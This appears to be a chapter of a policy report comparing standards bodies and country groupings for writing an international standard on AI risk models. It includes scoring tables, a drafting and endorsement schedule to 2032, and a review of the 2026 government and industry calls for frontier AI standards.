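Critics of these limits can quote Justice White's dissent in the Allied case. He argued that legislatures rely on private standards because the people who write them understand the products, and that these are mostly the people who design, make and sell the products. He thought that discouraging them from taking part would make the standards less useful.

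This is a good reason to hear from developers, but it doesn't show that they need a large share of the votes. In the Allied case, the expert panel had approved plastic tubing, and the steel companies overruled it by recruiting voters, most of whom couldn't follow the discussion. In the Hydrolevel case, two experts with a commercial motive gave a technically wrong answer. The majority in the Allied case also distinguished voting on a standard from trying to persuade an independent group that votes on it. Developers could try to persuade the voters without limit, and a few should also have seats, because they may notice problems that outsiders would miss.

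The harder problem is that developers could withhold their evidence if they can't control how the committee uses it. The standard could give them a reason to share it by setting a cautious default. In the opening section's two-step example, the standard could require the dependent estimate of 0.41 instead of 0.25 unless the developer showed reviewers test results that justified a lower figure. Some estimates would then be too high at first, but developers would have both the evidence and the motive to correct them.

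## Combining bodies and planning the work

No body that could write a standard for AI risk models does well on all five tests. A sponsor can accept one body's weaknesses, or split the job so that one organisation writes the text, another runs the vote and others give the standard force abroad. Splitting the job brings in more kinds of expertise and more governments, but every handover takes time and gives someone a new chance to weaken the text.

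### Six candidates on five tests

| Body | Speed | Expertise | Openness to civil society | International legitimacy | Exposure to industry capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASME-led committee | 51 months | Strong on PRA, weak on frontier AI | No public-interest member on the nuclear committee | Mainly the US | One-third limit; few ties to AI developers |
| SC 42 | 38 months | Many experts, few known risk modellers | Depends on each national body | One vote per country, including the US and China | No public list of employers |
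| JTC 21 | 41 months | Short of technical experts | Funded groups, but without votes | Legal force in the EU | Employers hidden; Commission can reject the text |
| IEEE | 40 to 62 months | AI specialists and reliability engineers | Free to draft, fee to vote | No EU recognition | Employers public; developers can block a draft |
| NIST and INCITS | 38 months, projected | A few government evaluators | Free comments, paid votes | Mainly the US | Trade association runs the ballot |
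| Industry bodies | Months | Know the systems, new to risk estimates | No votes | California and the accord's auditors | Developers hold every Forum board seat |

The speed figures don't all cover the same stages. JTC 21's 41 months run from the Commission's request to the citation that gives the standard legal force, while ASME's 51 months exclude the 22 months the NRC then took to endorse the text. ASME's first draft was public after 13 months, whereas SC 42 normally keeps its drafts inside the committee until the enquiry vote.

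The scores in the next table are the author's judgement. They run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), and the speed score includes some credit for an early public draft. Each of the last two columns is the sum of the five scores, with one test counted three times, so the maximum is 35.

| Body | Speed | Expertise | Openness | Legitimacy | Resistance to capture | Total, speed first | Total, legitimacy first |
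|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASME-led committee | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| SC 42 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 17 | 23 |
| JTC 21 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 18 | 22 |
| IEEE | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| NIST and INCITS | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 17 |
| Industry bodies | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 13 |

When every test counts equally, five of the six options score 13 or 14, and the industry bodies score 11. The choice therefore depends heavily on what the sponsor values most. Prioritizing speed moves the industry bodies from last place to first, while prioritizing international legitimacy leaves them last and puts SC 42 first.

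The industry bodies' win on speed is suspect because they score 1, the lowest possible score, on three tests. A sponsor who refuses any body with a 1 would choose NIST and INCITS instead. A single point would also change several of the rankings. IEEE would earn a 4 for expertise if its AI specialists and reliability engineers really worked together, and it would then tie with NIST and INCITS on the speed-first total. ASME's 4 for resistance to capture is based on the assumption that most of its PRA specialists have no ties to AI developers. A new committee that recruited mainly from AI companies would deserve a 2.

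The scores also average over users, but a sponsor may have only one user in mind. A sponsor writing only for the European Commission needs CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, regardless of the total scores.

The main argument for combining the candidates is that four of them score highest on different tests: the industry bodies on speed, ASME on expertise and resistance to capture, IEEE on openness, and SC 42 on legitimacy.

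### The 2024 comparison of country groupings

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) is an earlier comparison of groups of countries rather than standards bodies. AI safety institutes are government organisations with technical staff who test advanced models. To assess which countries' institutes should work together on standards, the paper rates three groupings on responsiveness (how fast they could write and revise a text), legitimacy and expertise.

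| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly US allies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with those signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42's full membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

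The ratings for SC 42 match its scores above and are based on the committee's record. The ratings for the other two groupings are forecasts, since neither had written a standard. The paper's idea of legitimacy also combines broad participation, protection from industry capture and endorsement by the countries that matter. SC 42 rates "high" overall, even though the paper warns that its national bodies mostly lack deep AI expertise and could repeat industry's views. If resistance to capture is scored separately, SC 42 gets a 2 for it and a 5 for international legitimacy.

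The paper's most useful suggestion is that the groupings could work in parallel. A small group of like-minded countries could write a text quickly and later submit it to SC 42. The paper considers this group a good fit for standards on processes and measurement, which roughly describes a standard for AI risk models. But it says most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff.

Since then the institutes have changed more than the standards bodies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now describes the American institute as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The institutes' network has become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network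 has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya, and completed its first guidance on best practice in July. A small group has begun to write shared texts, much as the paper proposed, although the guidance covers how to evaluate models, not how to estimate risk.

The British AI Security Institute went further in October, when it offered in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. It added that it isn't trying to impose requirements on them.

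Even a grouping of the United States and China now seems less unlikely. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that in September the US Treasury Secretary and China's vice premier discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. That is close to the paper's own example of what the two countries might agree on, but it falls far short of an agreement on how to calculate a probability.

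### Dividing the work

The work consists of drafting the text, balloting it, making it international and endorsing it. Few bodies are good at more than two of these, but a body's weaknesses matter less if it does only the job that suits it. NIST's drafting process has no votes and no duty to answer objections, but a first draft doesn't require them. SC 42 is slow and has few risk modellers, which would matter less because it would receive a finished text that specialists had already debated.

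NIST is a good choice for the draft because anyone can comment for free and any standards body can reuse the result. Independent modellers should do most of the writing, and developers should supply test results. ASME is probably the best choice for the ballot, and the Society for Risk Analysis could nominate experts on attackers. INCITS would be more convenient because its AI committee also prepares the US position in SC 42, but industry has more influence in INCITS than in ASME. After the ballot, SC 42 would give other countries a vote, and regulators could endorse the text with exceptions, as the NRC does with standards for nuclear plants.

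A sponsor should also pay two or three of the original drafters to follow the text through every stage. By the time SC 42 votes, most people in the discussion will not have seen the evidence behind a clause on dependence. If nobody is there to explain why the drafters worded it as they did, the committee will accept a delegate's plausible edit without challenge.

### How a text moves from one body to another

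A standards body can turn down a zero draft, since NIST submits it only for "consideration" (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation*, 2026). If it accepts the draft, it starts its normal procedure with a good text to work from.

NIST would also have to agree to take up the topic. If it extends the project, it may revisit the topics left over from the pilot, which are AI terminology and labels for synthetic content, but risk models would be a new request. If NIST refuses, ASME could recruit a project team to write the draft, as it did for nuclear plants.

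ANSI can submit a finished American standard to ISO and IEC on the fast track. The INCITS committee would have a say in whether the United States supports it, so ASME can't simply bypass INCITS. The fast track also gives other countries only 12 weeks to examine a text they didn't write. A sponsor could instead offer the American standard as the first working draft of an ordinary SC 42 project. Other countries could then shape it and would have more reason to vote for it, but at the pace of ISO/IEC 42001 this would take about three years.

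CEN and CENELEC can then adopt the ISO text, as they did in 2023 with SC 42's vocabulary standard, published in 2022. The adopted text would still need a request and a citation from the Commission, which passed over ISO/IEC 42001 because its goals and definitions differed from the AI Act's. A similar mismatch would be easiest to avoid during the American drafting stage, when Commission officials, like any member of the public, could email NIST a comment on the definition of risk.

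### A schedule from first draft to endorsement

The schedule below starts in January 2027 and gives each step the time its closest precedent took. It assumes that NIST accepts the topic and that each body starts as soon as the previous one finishes.

| Step | Precedent | Months | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST publishes an outline | NIST's outline on AI testing | 5 | June 2027 |
| NIST publishes a full draft | NIST's draft on AI documentation | 11 more | May 2028 |
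| ASME ballots and publishes the standard | ASME's nuclear standard, from its second public draft | 22 | March 2030 |
| A US regulator endorses it for trial use | The NRC and the advanced reactor standard | 13 | April 2031 |
| ISO and IEC publish it, in parallel with the US endorsement | IEEE 7000 | 14 | May 2031 |
| JTC 21 adopts it and the Commission cites it | EN 18286, from public enquiry to citation | 12 | May 2032 |

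The path from the first full draft to an American endorsement takes 35 months, and the European citation comes 13 months later. These dates are more likely to be too early than too late. The 22 months for the ballot assume that NIST's draft would be as mature as ASME's second one, which itself needed a rescue. The schedule allows 13 months for the endorsement, but the NRC took 22 to endorse the original nuclear standard, and at that pace the endorsement would slip to January 2032. IEEE 7000 had an easier path through ISO than this standard would have, because it didn't raise any company's risk estimates.

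The endorsement step also depends on an American regulator for frontier AI with the NRC's powers and expertise, which doesn't exist. Until Congress creates one, the nearest substitutes are a California agency that tells developers which standard it prefers, or auditors who adopt the text together. The EU's AI Office could treat the March 2030 edition as evidence of the state of the art as soon as ASME publishes it, without waiting until 2032.

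By May 2032 the European text would rest on evidence that the drafters gathered in 2027 and 2028. The committee should therefore separate the rules likely to last, such as those on documentation and dependence, from the rules on which test results count as evidence. It could then revise the evidence rules while the main text was still going through approval. Otherwise European authorities would be enforcing a first edition that its drafters had already abandoned.

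### What an interim document can do

A sponsor could have a usable interim document by January 2028 instead of waiting until 2030. A small group of independent modellers would agree on the text and open it for public comment. NIST published the first full draft of its AI Risk Management Framework eight months after it first asked for ideas, so a year is realistic for an interim document.

Some of the material for a standard already exists. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance about evaluating "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives its users. Uplift is the difference between the two columns of the ransomware table. SaferAI's cyber risk models provide worked examples, and the Frontier Model Forum's survey lists harms.

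The ransomware model shows what such a document could achieve. Suppose the AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak at hacking, and that the chances of getting in, running the malware and escaping detection are each 0.2 higher if it is strong and 0.2 lower if it is weak. The average chance at each step stays the same, but expected damage rises from $54 million a year to about $79 million. A developer that followed the interim document would publish both figures, so readers could see how much the estimate depends on this assumption. If developers report to California every quarter, each will send about 12 summaries before ASME's edition appears in March 2030, and an interim document could cover the last eight.

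If the work stopped at a document written by a few modellers, a developer that disliked the $79 million figure could correctly object that they never had to answer its arguments. OMB's circular gives US agencies less reason to rely on a text written without a balance of interests or an appeals process. The document could never gain the presumption of conformity under European law, so the AI Office would have to defend it in every dispute. Nobody would have a duty to revise it. A small group that chose its own members can also make mistakes that a ballot of outsiders might catch.

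The loss is smaller for developers who cooperate, because California's law binds a company to a promise to follow an interim document just as it would to a promise to follow an ISO standard. The full procedure mostly adds leverage over companies that would not have volunteered.

The interim document should therefore also serve as the ballot draft. If ASME started balloting it in January 2028, the standard could appear in November 2029, four months ahead of schedule. The drafters would need to write it as requirements from the start, since converting a discussion paper into requirements would use up the time saved.

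### The autumn 2026 calls for international standards

Governments and companies called for international standards on frontier AI several times between September and November 2026. None of these calls assigned anyone to write a standard for risk models, but they show who might use one.

OpenAI published its proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September. The company wants the United States to lead the work through the US centre at NIST and national industry bodies, with help from safety institutes in ten other countries. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", according to the text quoted in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026). Each government would decide whether to put them into law. The standards would cover progress towards AI that develops its own successors, human oversight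 of automated research, and incident reporting. A standard for risk models could draw on all of these, especially shared incident reports, which would give modellers some real events to check their estimates against.

An obvious weakness of OpenAI's plan is that it depends on the small, poorly funded US centre. The plan also calls for consulting developers, independent experts and academics. Constantin's account doesn't mention consumer or rights groups.

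Other governments want something stronger. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of Finland, asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asks governments to coordinate common standards. It also urges UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. The first version listed leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. By the next day the list had grown to 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). It did not include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India, so most of the countries with large AI developers were missing.

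On 9 November, three of those absentees, Britain, France and Japan, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published. So did six other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. This is the most promising of the appeals for a sponsor, because a standard for technical adequacy would produce comparable findings. The declaration names no drafting body and sets no deadline, and Google, Meta and xAI didn't sign it.

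Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The most relevant of its four proposed guardrails is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, for which they would need criteria. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A sponsor should ask the institute now to cover the soundness of risk estimates in those standards.

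The compact could bring the United States and China into the same discussion, since both belong to the G20, but it would probably have to be general to win their support. Britain can't yet offer much legal force. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law.

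### What could go wrong

The most likely problem is competing standards, because several organisations have reason to write one. INCITS has its frontier framework, three developers plan a Standards Authority, and the Paris signatories and the British institute have both promised standards. Ziosi and colleagues noted in 2025 that proposals for managing frontier risk were multiplying, often with no explanation of how they related to formal standards. In California, a developer could choose whichever competing standard gave the lowest risk estimate, for example one that measured added risk against rival models.

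Some rivalry is useful while there are still competing methods, but a sponsor should try to prevent conflict over the few points that make estimates comparable, such as the baseline and the treatment of dependence. The easiest way is to persuade the other groups to cite one document on those points and write whatever they like about the rest.

The international ballot could also weaken the text. A minority of countries can block a draft, so the editors would be under pressure to change "shall" to "should" wherever enough delegations objected. The country that wrote the strict version could then have trouble keeping it, because a developer could argue that a national rule stricter than the international standard was a barrier to trade. WTO rules allow a government to depart from an international standard that wouldn't achieve a legitimate aim such as safety, but the government would have to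 defend that choice.

Before submitting the text, the sponsor should decide which clauses are so important that it would withdraw the proposal rather than lose them. The clause on dependence should be one of these. The American edition can stay in force whatever happens in SC 42, and regulators can keep endorsing it. They could also endorse the international edition, provided that developers treat certain of its recommendations as requirements.

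A less noticeable failure would be that nobody replaces the interim document. Developers will have built their records around it, the funder may think the work is finished, and the drafters will have moved on to other projects. Temporary arrangements can last a long time even under a strong regulator. For example, the NRC's trial endorsement of the advanced reactor standard was still in place after more than four years.

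An expiry date on the interim document would help, as long as the ballot is funded before the document comes out. If the document expired at the end of 2030, ASME would have nine months to spare on the schedule above. ASME's nuclear standard ran more than a year late, so the drafters should be able to extend the date once if they publish a reason.
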